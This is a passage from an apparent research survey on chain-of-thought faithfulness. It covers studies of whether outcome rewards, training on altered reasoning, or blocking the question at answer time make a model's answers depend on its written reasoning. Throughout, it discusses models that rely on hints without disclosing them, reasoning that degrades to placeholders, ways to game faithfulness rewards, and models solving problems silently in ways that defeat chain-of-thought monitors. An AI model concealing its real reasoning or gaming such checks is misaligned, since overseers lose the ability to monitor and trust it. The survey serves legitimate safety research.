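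Results for the base version of the same model, which had no instruction tuning, support the argument better. Over 2,000 steps, the average effect of its reasoning across the six tasks rose from about 41% to 65%, while the average effect of the cue fell from about 56% to 15%. Almost all of the increase in the reasoning's effect came from arithmetic, and on addition the effect rose from 5% to 98%. But the number of causal chains only went from zero to one, back to zero, and then to two, because the cue still had a significant effect on most tasks. So outcome rewards can teach a model to use its reasoning when it hardly does so at the start. The instruction-tuned model already used its reasoning, which may be why it gained so little.

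Their explanation is that training on correct answers discourages reliance on irrelevant features of the prompt. To measure this reliance, they added one or two useless conditions to each MATH500 problem, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a question that contains neither letter. The instruction-tuned model lost 39% of its accuracy, in relative terms, before training and about 17% after. Across both runs, checkpoints with more causal chains tended to lose less accuracy, but the correlation of −0.68 was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.065).

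A model distilled on the same data did better than the model trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, but worse on problems with useless conditions. This supports the claim that rewarding correct answers makes models harder to distract, which is narrower than the argument's claim.

### Whether the reasoning becomes more informative

Several groups had noticed that reasoning also becomes easier to monitor early in outcome-based training, although monitorability isn't rewarded. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this is. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on maths, code, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these. They then added hints to test questions and had another model read the reasoning to detect whether a hint had changed the answer. Their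 score, which mainly measures disclosure, multiplies the share of hint-driven answers detected by the share of other answers correctly judged unaffected. It is the square of the balanced detection score, which is the geometric mean of those two shares.

The gift turned out to depend on the training data. These are the average gains in the score for the two models, on science, code and some general questions:

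| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best checkpoint in the period, so chance inflates it a little and makes later progress look smaller. Still, training on science slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's score on science and considerably lowered its score on code. Then training on instruction-following data after the other training raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.566 in the smaller model. Higher accuracy did not reliably come with a higher score. If rewarding correct answers were enough, the subject of the questions should matter much less than it did.

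Xiong and colleagues also looked at attention weights, a rough guide to how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text as it writes. Detection scores tended to be higher when the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and when the answer attended less to the reasoning. They warn that a model might score well by staying close to the prompt while its answer depends little on its reasoning. A more direct test, in which they swapped the conclusion at the end of the reasoning, was more reassuring. Qwen3-4B's checkpoints with high detection scores also tended to follow the swapped conclusion. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two measures agreed on maths but much less consistently on general questions.

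### Better answers with emptier reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more directly in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They scored separately whether the model uses its reasoning and whether a reader could use it.

The first is causal importance. Take an instruction z, reasoning x of N tokens, and the model's answer y. Cut the reasoning off after token k, and let $p_k = p(y \mid z, x_{1:k})$ be the probability that the model now gives to that same answer. Then

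$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_N)\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The score works like Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test, except that the reasoning is cut off at every token and the comparison uses answer probabilities instead of changed answers. The score is close to zero if the model already gives 1167737 a high probability before adding any digits, and high if that probability rises only after the last carry.

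The second score is sufficiency. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning, leaving x′, and a verifier model (GPT-4o-mini) follows x′ to an answer twice, once with the question in view and once without:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}(z, x') = \hat{y}(x'), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This resembles the condition $p(y \mid z, x) = p(y \mid x)$ that Wang and colleagues set for a faithful chain, but it applies to the verifier. Reasoning can contain everything a reader needs even when the model that wrote it takes its answer from the question. A high causal importance score doesn't rule out a direct path from question to answer, since the answer can depend on both the question and the reasoning. Good scores are therefore necessary for the chain but don't establish it.

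Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, using 20,000 examples for each task. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1, meaning that the model's answer was largely determined before it began to reason. Tasks that started with low scores rarely recovered.

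The reasoning text changed in matching ways. On a geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and intersections. On a task requiring a series of operations on a matrix, its answers improved, but it wrote only a vague plan with no intermediate matrices. The most extreme case was Llama 3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. At the end of training, its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt.

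Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Below that, sufficiency fell on most tasks. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn many of these puzzles without reasoning, so they repeated the training with a prompt that made it answer immediately. The model trained to answer immediately did 5.3 points better on average than the model trained to reason on tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15. The model trained to reason was ahead by 18 points where at least one score had ended high.

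This is close to what the GRPO example predicts. Reward reinforces reasoning when the reasoning improves the answer, but otherwise the text before the answer can get worse without lowering the reward. This result also fits Nie and colleagues' finding that unsupported steps increased under outcome rewards.

Both scores can also improve when accuracy rises by less than 50 points. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. But the example that Yu and colleagues print from this run shows that a response can earn the full outcome reward with wrong reasoning. The problem is to find the area enclosed by y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5),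 calculates half of 6 times 1.5, and also gets 4.5. Its steps are concrete and lead to its answer, but the triangle is not the region in the problem.

### Two remedies

The first remedy is a little supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning alone, leaving out the answers, and then ran the usual outcome-based training. The approximate results at the end were:

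| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without examples and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of examples. This gain casts some doubt on the idea that these puzzles didn't need reasoning, since written steps helped once the model could produce good ones. Outcome rewards had not led the model to such steps, presumably because GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally.

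Sixty-four examples is a small price, but somebody has to have a stronger model that can solve the task. The second remedy avoids this by adding one of the scores to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}.$$

To save computation, they measured causal importance at ten points in the reasoning instead of at every token. A weight of 1.0 worked best for both scores. Rewarding either score generally raised the other too. Final accuracy was about the same as with outcome rewards alone, though accuracy rose more slowly at first. The extra reward gave the model no new information about the task, so it did not reliably help where accuracy started near zero.

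A model could cheat on the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, since the verifier would then have the question either way. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter score that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and that score improved too. A model could also cheat on the causal importance reward by committing to an answer later without doing any more work in the steps. There is some evidence that this did not happen, because sufficiency rose at the same time and the reasoning contained more concrete steps and calculations, though also a narrower vocabulary than after fine-tuning.

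Both remedies keep the reward for correct answers but add either examples of good reasoning or a reward for using the reasoning. Neither addition would be needed if rewarding correct answers were enough.

### When a task needs written reasoning

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither study found that outcome rewards reliably make an instruction-tuned model depend more on its reasoning. In Fu and colleagues' instruction-tuned model, the average effect of the reasoning fell by 2.5 points even as the labels improved. Task difficulty may partly explain why Fu and colleagues found improvement and Yu and colleagues found decay. Fu and colleagues trained on maths problems that a small model has to work through, while many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles were easy to answer directly.

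The relevant variable is how much better a particular model does with written reasoning than without it, not how difficult the task is. GPT-3.5 did worse on six-digit addition when it wrote out its steps, and its answers did not depend on them, although most people would find the sum tedious without paper. A puzzle can also be so hard that the model produces no useful reasoning for rewards to reinforce, as on the eight tasks before fine-tuning. Outcome rewards should work best when the model fails without reasoning but sometimes succeeds with it.

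Xiong and colleagues sorted maths problems by how many of 16 attempts the 1.5-billion-parameter model got right, then trained it on each group for 400 steps. The average detection score was 0.39 after training on the easy problems, 0.36 after a mixture and 0.21 after the hard ones, where correct answers were too rare for the model to learn much. Harder test questions also lowered the score. They suspect that a model facing a problem beyond its ability relies on the hint without mentioning it. So a hard question can make reasoning more necessary but, if the prompt offers a shortcut, can also make the reasoning less likely to disclose what the model relied on.

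A cleaner test of need would keep the question and the model the same and change only what the model can recall. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) came close to this by asking the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Models have seen far less text in Yoruba, so they know less when answering in it. The researchers hypothesize that a model relies more on its reasoning when it cannot recall the answer. Reliance should therefore be greater in Yoruba on questions of knowledge, such as medicine or world religions, but differ little between languages on mathematics and formal logic, where the model has to compute the answer in any language.

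The researchers replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and measured whether the probability of the original answer dropped. On the knowledge questions, it dropped for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. A relative drop of about 1% was enough to count, so most of these answers did not change. Answers also changed more often in Yoruba, though. Among knowledge questions that a model had answered in both languages, the replacement changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For the reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

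The study used four models with four to eight billion parameters, which gave valid answers with reasoning to 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. In some of the stricter checks, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a language, they relied on it no more for less confident answers than for others. Resck and colleagues take this as a sign that the cause lies at the level of the language. Another possible explanation is that confidence was a poor measure of recall, because the researchers measured it after the model had read its own reasoning, when it was usually almost certain. Even so, the study is useful evidence that the same model can use its reasoning or ignore it on the same question, depending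 on what else it can base its answer on.

Even when a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may not be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes several levels of necessity and reports monitoring failures at three of them, in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

The larger difficulty for this view is that stronger models can solve more problems without written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of their tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition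 student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. For the earlier models tested, the limit was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still use the reasoning when it writes some. But when a model can solve a problem without written steps, a correct answer is no longer evidence that the steps produced it, and rewarding correct answers does less to favour steps that do.

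Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, trace models' ability to reason without writing largely to stages of development before reinforcement learning. Models that predict text better after their initial training are better at it, and some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that outcome-based training might stop favouring legible reasoning as developers scaled it up. Models also differ in which tasks they need written steps to answer correctly, so even if rewarding correct answers makes one generation's answers depend on its written reasoning, developers can't assume it will do the same for the next.

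## The view that models need training on altered reasoning and questions

Developers can change the training data so that a model has to use the reasoning to get the answer right, even when the question is easy. They then don't have to rely on hard tasks to make the answer depend on the reasoning.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning data don't require a model's answer to depend on its reasoning. Each question z comes with one piece of reasoning x and one answer y, and training raises the probability $p(y \mid z, x)$. If 625126 + 542611 always appears with the same steps and the total 1167737, a model that gets the total directly from the question fits the data as well as one that gets it from the steps.

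Now suppose the data also contain the same question with altered steps x′ and the total y′ that follows from them. A model that ignores the steps has to give two different totals for the same question. The best it can do is to give each a probability of one half, so its average loss can't fall below log 2:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(y \mid z) + \log p(y' \mid z)\big] \;\geq\; \log 2 \approx 0.69.$$

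A model that follows the steps can bring the same loss close to zero, so training favours it. Pairing some altered questions with the original reasoning and answer also helps, because the question then predicts the answer less reliably than the reasoning does.

### How a small model stops using its reasoning

The argument assumes that models will take the direct path if the data let them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, tested this on models small enough to train many times over. (This is a different group from the one behind CASE.) They trained three-layer transformers, tiny versions of the networks behind language models, on arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 97. One example is

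$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 18 - 19 \;\to\; 96.$$

Here the question Z is 2 × 9 − 19, the reasoning X is 18 − 19, and the answer Y is 96, because −1 equals 96 modulo 97. The model can compute 96 from the reasoning with one subtraction, or from the question with a multiplication and a subtraction.

The researchers then corrupted some of the two million training examples by replacing one of the multiplied numbers in the question, or the first number in the reasoning, with a random number. They left the answers unchanged. After training, they put a random number into the model's own reasoning and checked whether its most likely answer changed.

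With clean data, the models almost always followed the reasoning, although ignoring it would have fitted the data equally well. So the argument is right that ordinary data fit both rules, but a model doesn't necessarily learn to ignore the reasoning. Wang, Alazali and Zhong suggest that training favours the simpler rule, which here was to follow the reasoning, because that took one subtraction, while working from the question took a multiplication and then a subtraction. To test this, they made the question's calculation longer, and the models then kept using the reasoning even when it contained more errors.

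Errors in the reasoning had little effect up to a threshold, and above it the models quickly stopped using the reasoning. Where a model ended up depended on which part of the data was less reliable:

| Corrupted questions | Corrupted reasoning | The model's behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Follows the reasoning |
| 10% | 10% | Spreads its probability over all answers when question and reasoning disagree |
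| 1% | 10% | Answers from the question and ignores the reasoning |

The model that ended up ignoring its reasoning had followed it early in training, then passed through a stage where it was uncertain when the question and the reasoning disagreed. Wang, Alazali and Zhong infer that prolonged supervised fine-tuning may make reasoning less faithful. Their experiments used very small models with one reasoning step and no ordinary language, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. They do show a plausible mechanism, since worked solutions collected for fine-tuning also contain reasoning errors followed by correct answers.

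The experiment also suggests how to build altered data. With 10% of the reasoning corrupted, raising the share of corrupted questions from 1% to 10% kept the model from switching to answering from the question alone, consistent with the argument for altering questions. Altering the reasoning can do harm, however, because these models learned to ignore their steps from examples in which a step was wrong but the answer was unchanged. A method that alters the reasoning therefore has to change the answer as well, or penalise the model for keeping the old one.

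### Giving altered reasoning its own answer

FRODO, Paul and colleagues' method, changes the answer as well. It uses two small models, one to write the reasoning and another to answer from it.

To train the writer, the researchers collected correct reasoning from GPT-3 and prompted a large model for bad alternatives, which were either irrelevant or led to a different answer. They fine-tuned the writer on the correct reasoning and then used preference optimisation, with the loss

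$$-\log \sigma\big(f(x, z) - f(x', z)\big).$$

The function *f* increases with how much training has raised the probability of that reasoning, and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the writer's probability of producing the correct reasoning x rises relative to that of the alternative x′.

The answering model reads the question and the reasoning. Its loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

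$$-\log p(y \mid z, x), \qquad -\log p(y' \mid z, x'), \qquad \max\big(0,\; 1 - [h(z, x, y) - h(z, x', y)]\big).$$

The first two parts apply the argument about log 2 by training the model to give one answer after the correct reasoning and another after the altered reasoning. In the third part, *h* is the model's raw score for an answer, and the original answer should score at least one point lower after the altered reasoning than after the correct reasoning. In the Poseidon example, the model learns to answer no after reasoning about Vulcan and yes after reasoning about Neptune, although the question mentions Vulcan both times.

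Paul and colleagues tested FRODO on four sets of common-sense and science questions. The most useful comparison is with a baseline that has the same pair of models but trains them only on correct reasoning. With T5-large, a model of 770 million parameters, FRODO was 4.7 to 5.7 points more accurate than this baseline on every task. To measure dependence, they gave a three-billion-parameter version reasoning from GPT-4 that led to a different answer, and recorded the loss of accuracy:

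| Training | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | QuaRel (everyday physics) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Correct reasoning | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO without the altered-answer loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |

The altered-answer loss contributed most, which is consistent with the argument. But the gain on QuaRel is only two points, which is small for a method that trains directly on this kind of example. One reason may be that the baseline already depended on the reasoning in a trivial way. Reasoning for multiple-choice questions often contains the answer, and Paul and colleagues found that the baseline learned to copy it.

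Part of the larger gain on StrategyQA may come from higher accuracy. FRODO raised the three-billion-parameter version's accuracy on that task from 65.1% to 82.1%, and the scores used to measure the gain don't include Fu and colleagues' correction for how far accuracy can fall.

The preference training had a smaller effect on the link from question to reasoning. The researchers read 100 pieces of reasoning and judged 77% relevant on QuaRel and 59% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, compared with 74% and 54% after fine-tuning alone.

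### Penalising an unchanged answer

FRODO needs a large model to write the altered reasoning before training starts. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, instead alter the model's own reasoning as training goes on. They call the method Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization, or CSR. Each training step works as follows:

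1. The model writes reasoning x and an answer to question z.
2. A small editing model changes one to three important elements of the reasoning, such as a plus sign to a minus sign, giving x′.
3. A checking program confirms that x was valid and x′ is not. If this check fails, the program skips the penalty.
4. The model reads the question with x′, and the program compares its new probabilities for the answers with the old ones.

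With $y^*$ for the correct answer, the loss is

$$-\log p(y^* \mid z, x) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y \mid z, x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid z, x')\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, grows as two sets of probabilities differ more. Because the formula subtracts it, the loss is higher when breaking the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged. The weight λ is usually 0.5. Unlike FRODO's loss, this one doesn't specify what the new answer should be, so a model can lower it by giving any different answer, including a random one.

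In one example, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The model's reasoning ends with 20 − 8 = 12, which is then edited to 20 + 8 = 12. A model with ordinary fine-tuning still answers 12, while the CSR model answers 28. Akter and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model ignores its reasoning, but its answer doesn't establish this, because a model that copied the last number of the edited line would also answer 12. The 28 is more informative, because that number appears nowhere in the text and the CSR model must have used the altered sign to get it.

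The main tests used Llama-2-13B. The measure of dependence was the share of correctly answered questions for which a logical edit to the reasoning changed the answer. The strongest competing method on most tasks was a process reward model, which scores individual steps during training.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Process reward model | CSR | Accuracy, ordinary → CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.4% | 52.3% | 85.1% | 81.3% → 80.5% |
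| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 25.1% | 49.8% | 84.6% | 78.1% → 77.2% |
| ProofWriter | 19.8% | 47.9% | 82.3% | 76.8% → 76.1% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 28.7% | 41.4% | 67.3% | 70.8% → 70.1% |

These are by far the largest gains of any method in this family, though the measure is very close to what the loss rewards. A model could also score well by changing its answer after any edit. Akter and colleagues checked for this with paraphrases that kept the meaning. On PubMedQA, the share of answers that stayed the same after a paraphrase rose from 65.8% to 86.2%.

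The editing model helps but isn't essential, since swapping operators at random was enough to raise the GSM8K score from 22.4% to 61.2%. The kind of task matters more. In a trial where the model had to find and cite passages to answer open questions, the score rose only from 18.3% to 34.9%. An arithmetic operator is easy to find and change, but it is much harder to identify which word in a paragraph of evidence the argument depends on.

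The paper gives the gain on HotpotQA as 60.6 points in the text and 59.5 in a table, and it describes a planning dataset that its main results don't cover. Its narrow error margins therefore understate the uncertainty about the size of the effect.

### Choosing reasoning whose steps matter

A simpler idea is to fine-tune on reasoning that passes a test of faithfulness. In 2024, Tanneru, Ley and colleagues tried this in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* and found only limited gains. This may be because the selected data, like ordinary data, still pair each question with one piece of reasoning and one answer, so the model can learn to reproduce that kind of reasoning without using it. By contrast, FRODO and CSR also train the model on what should happen when the reasoning changes.

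Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025), in *FRIT*, keep the selection but add a bad example to each good one. Their program first finds out which steps matter:

1. The model answers a question in numbered steps.
2. The program replaces one step with an unrelated fact, which it takes from a store of 350,000 and rewrites in the style of the original step.
3. The model continues from there to a new answer.
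4. If the answer changes, the step mattered and stays. If not, the program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model tries again until it reaches its original answer another way.

The result is the preferred reasoning, x⁺, in which every step has passed the test. The rejected reasoning, x⁻, is the model's first attempt with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact. Suppose the question is how many apples Alice has if she starts with 3 and Bob gives her 2. The preferred reasoning states both numbers and adds them. The rejected reasoning might replace the step about Bob's gift with unrelated arithmetic but still end with 5.

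Both versions end with the same answer y, so the model never sees altered reasoning leading to a new answer. Preference optimisation widens the gap between the probabilities of the two texts, compared with the gap before training. That gap has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\log \frac{p(x^+ \mid z)}{p(x^- \mid z)}}_{\text{which reasoning to write}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log \frac{p(y \mid z, x^+)}{p(y \mid z, x^-)}}_{\text{how far the answer depends on it}}$$

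Only the second part concerns how the answer depends on the reasoning. A model can meet the training objective through the first part alone, by becoming even less likely to insert an irrelevant fact in the middle of a calculation.

The results fit this weakness. Swaroop and colleagues ran three rounds of training with 480 questions each, and measured the share of steps whose replacement changed the answer:

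| Model and task | Steps that mattered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 63.2% → 66.6% | 35.0% → 42.6% |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP (short maths problems) | 43.9% → 45.4% | 82.0% → 82.2% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 83.9% → 84.7% | 27.4% → 29.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 32.9% → 33.6% | 91.4% → 96.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 26.9% → 27.3% | 95.5% → 96.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 39.6% → 41.1% | 44.0% → 50.0% |

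Only Mistral's gain on GSM8K is clearly larger than the error margins. The gains are also measured only against the untrained models. Without a comparison to a model fine-tuned on the preferred reasoning alone, it is impossible to tell whether the rejected examples helped.

Mistral's scores on StrategyQA raise a further doubt. Nearly 84% of its steps seemed to matter before training, though it got only 27% of the answers right and random guessing would get about half. The models chose their words partly at random, so a new continuation can end in a different answer by chance, especially when the model is unsure. A separate language model judged whether two answers were equivalent, and it may have failed to recognize some correct ones. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the reasoning became more faithful, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.6 points while the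 share of its steps that mattered barely changed.

They also point out that the labels in any method based on selection will go out of date during training, because whether a step matters depends on the model's current behavior. They therefore generated new pairs before each round. A later version of the work, called LIFT, scores steps by how much the log-probability of the answer falls, which detects smaller effects than checking whether the answer changes. According to its limitations section, training on such proxies could make a model appear more faithful than it is.

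### Following a wrong step

The correct answer to the question about Jessie is still 12. She bought crayons, so a person who saw 20 + 8 in the working would assume the plus sign was a mistake and correct it. Under CSR, however, answering 28 counts as a success. The main objection to training on altered reasoning is that it may teach a model to accept whatever steps it is given, including wrong ones.

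Stronger models sometimes correct altered steps, and the usual tests score them as less faithful when they do. When Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered steps for GSM8K problems, it tended to treat them as mistakes and continue with correct ones. Its indirect effect was 21.0, compared with 56.3 for ChatGPT.

A model can correct an error in its reasoning and still base its answer on that reasoning, provided that it writes the correction down. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models either explicitly corrected or followed steps inserted into their thinking. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the explicit corrections consistently counted as faithful more often than the cases where the model followed the step. Scoring explicit corrections as faithful seems right, because if a model writes that the sign should be a minus and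 then answers 12, a reader can see where the answer came from.

None of the three training methods encourages the model to correct altered reasoning explicitly. FRODO trains the answering model to give the wrong answer that wrong reasoning supports. CSR compares the answers immediately after the altered reasoning, so the model cannot write a correction first. FRIT lets the model continue, but if the model corrects the planted fact and returns to its original answer, the program classifies the replaced step as unimportant and deletes it. FRIT therefore tends to remove reasoning that can recover from an error. A loss that rewarded either a changed answer or an explicit correction would avoid this problem, but it would require a judge that can recognise corrections.

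So far, this training seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. CSR lowered it by less than one point on each of the four tasks, and accuracy rose with FRODO and FRIT. If models had often reached correct answers by ignoring their own bad steps, teaching them to follow those steps should have lowered accuracy considerably. But these tests use reasoning that the model, or its partner in FRODO's case, wrote for the question. They don't cover wrong steps from other sources, such as a faulty tool or a user who wants a particular answer. A model trained to follow its context might be more easily misled by such steps.

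The second half of the objection is that following altered reasoning doesn't make a model's own reasoning a record of how it decides. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four requirements for a faithful explanation: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Training on altered reasoning is meant to increase causal dependence. Completeness requires the reasoning to disclose what caused the answer, but no term in these losses penalises leaving out a cause, such as a professor's hint.

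Even after this training, a model's answer may not depend on its reasoning when nobody has altered that reasoning. A model's own steps usually agree with the question, so it would reach the same answer by following them or by answering directly from the question. It could therefore learn to follow the reasoning only when the two conflict, and to answer from the question otherwise. Such a model would fit every altered example and pass the tests, but its ordinary answers would still not depend on its reasoning. Some of the small transformers did learn to detect such conflicts, giving a confident answer when question and reasoning agreed and spreading their probability when they did not. The same experiments also give a reason to think this split behaviour is unlikely, because always following the reasoning is a simpler rule and training seems to favour simple rules. That reason is weaker for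 a large model, which may find many questions as easy to answer directly as from its steps.

Altered data can make the direct path from question to answer less rewarding during training, but the model can still read the question when it answers. In CASE, Wang and colleagues therefore combine altered data with a mask that blocks the direct path when the model answers.

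## The view that the direct path must be closed when the model answers

The argument for blocking the direct path is that training can discourage the model from answering straight from the question but can't make it impossible. In *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised unfaithful reasoning and found that the reasoning could look compliant while the answer often did not depend on it. If the model can't read the question when it answers, the answer has to come from the reasoning, whatever the model learned in training.

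With the direct path closed, the model can no longer look up a fact it left out of its reasoning, as it could in Nie and colleagues' open-book questions. Supporters of the view can count this drawback as an advantage, because the omission then shows up as an error that training can correct.

### Separate contexts and outside solvers

Two methods from 2023 closed part of the direct path without retraining the model. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had the model split a question into subquestions and answer each one in a fresh context that didn't contain the original question. To find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes two subquestions about when each band formed. After it has answered them, a program lists the subquestions and their answers (1996 and 2004) below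 the original question, and the model gives its final answer.

They compared this with ordinary reasoning and with a version that writes the same kind of subquestions and their answers in a single context. The tests used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

| | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
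| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Early-answering score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Most of the gain on planted mistakes came from the subquestion format, since subquestions in a single context did nearly as well. Separating the contexts made more difference when the user suggested an answer. A model that answers "When did Paramore form?" in a fresh context can't see that the user favours "no". But the model still reads the original question when it chooses the subquestions and when it combines the answers, which is probably why it still lost 9.2 points. Separating the contexts also lowered accuracy by four points, and the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own.

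In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had an ordinary solver, such as a Python interpreter, compute the answer instead of the language model. The model translates the question into a program with explanatory comments, and the solver runs it. If there are three cars in a car park and two more arrive, the model writes code that adds 3 and 2, and Python returns 5. The solver isn't given the question, so the answer can only come from the code.

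With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 72.3%. When the model had to work out the answers itself instead of passing its programs to the solver, accuracy fell by 50.8 points. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions mostly require knowledge of facts, the method got 63.0% right, compared with 72.5% for ordinary reasoning. Syntax errors in the program caused 29% of the method's failures on questions that ordinary reasoning got right.

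The solver guarantees that the answer depends on the program, but not that the program depends on the instructions. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's translation of the question into a program remains opaque. The model sees the question while writing the program, so on a yes-or-no question it could choose an answer first and then supply facts that lead to it. In one of their examples, the program correctly concluded that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but one of its steps listed Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan.

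Translation can also leave out facts that a reader would take for granted. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge. A solver given this rule and the fact that Harry read *Walden* can't conclude that he gained knowledge unless the translation also states that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

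Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, kept the reasoning in ordinary language and trained a model to answer after a program had deleted the question. In a Markovian process, what happens next depends only on the current state, and here the state is the reasoning. Training works as follows:

1. The model reads a question and writes several pieces of reasoning, each up to a fixed length of 50 to 150 tokens depending on the task.
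2. The program removes the question and measures the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after each piece.
3. It compares this with the probability from an untrained copy of the model that reads its own reasoning.
4. The update makes the more helpful pieces of reasoning more likely, and also teaches the model to predict the answer better from them.

Write $p_\theta$ for the model in training, $p_0$ for the untrained copy and $x_0$ for the copy's reasoning. The reward is

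$$R = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x_0),$$

and training maximises its average. Since the same model writes the reasoning and answers from it, the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, E[R] = E\big[\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid z) + \nabla_\theta R\,\big].$$

The term containing $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ trains the model to write better reasoning, and $\nabla_\theta R$ trains it to read that reasoning better. A penalty also keeps the reasoning close to what the model would have written before this training, which makes the model less likely to develop a private code.

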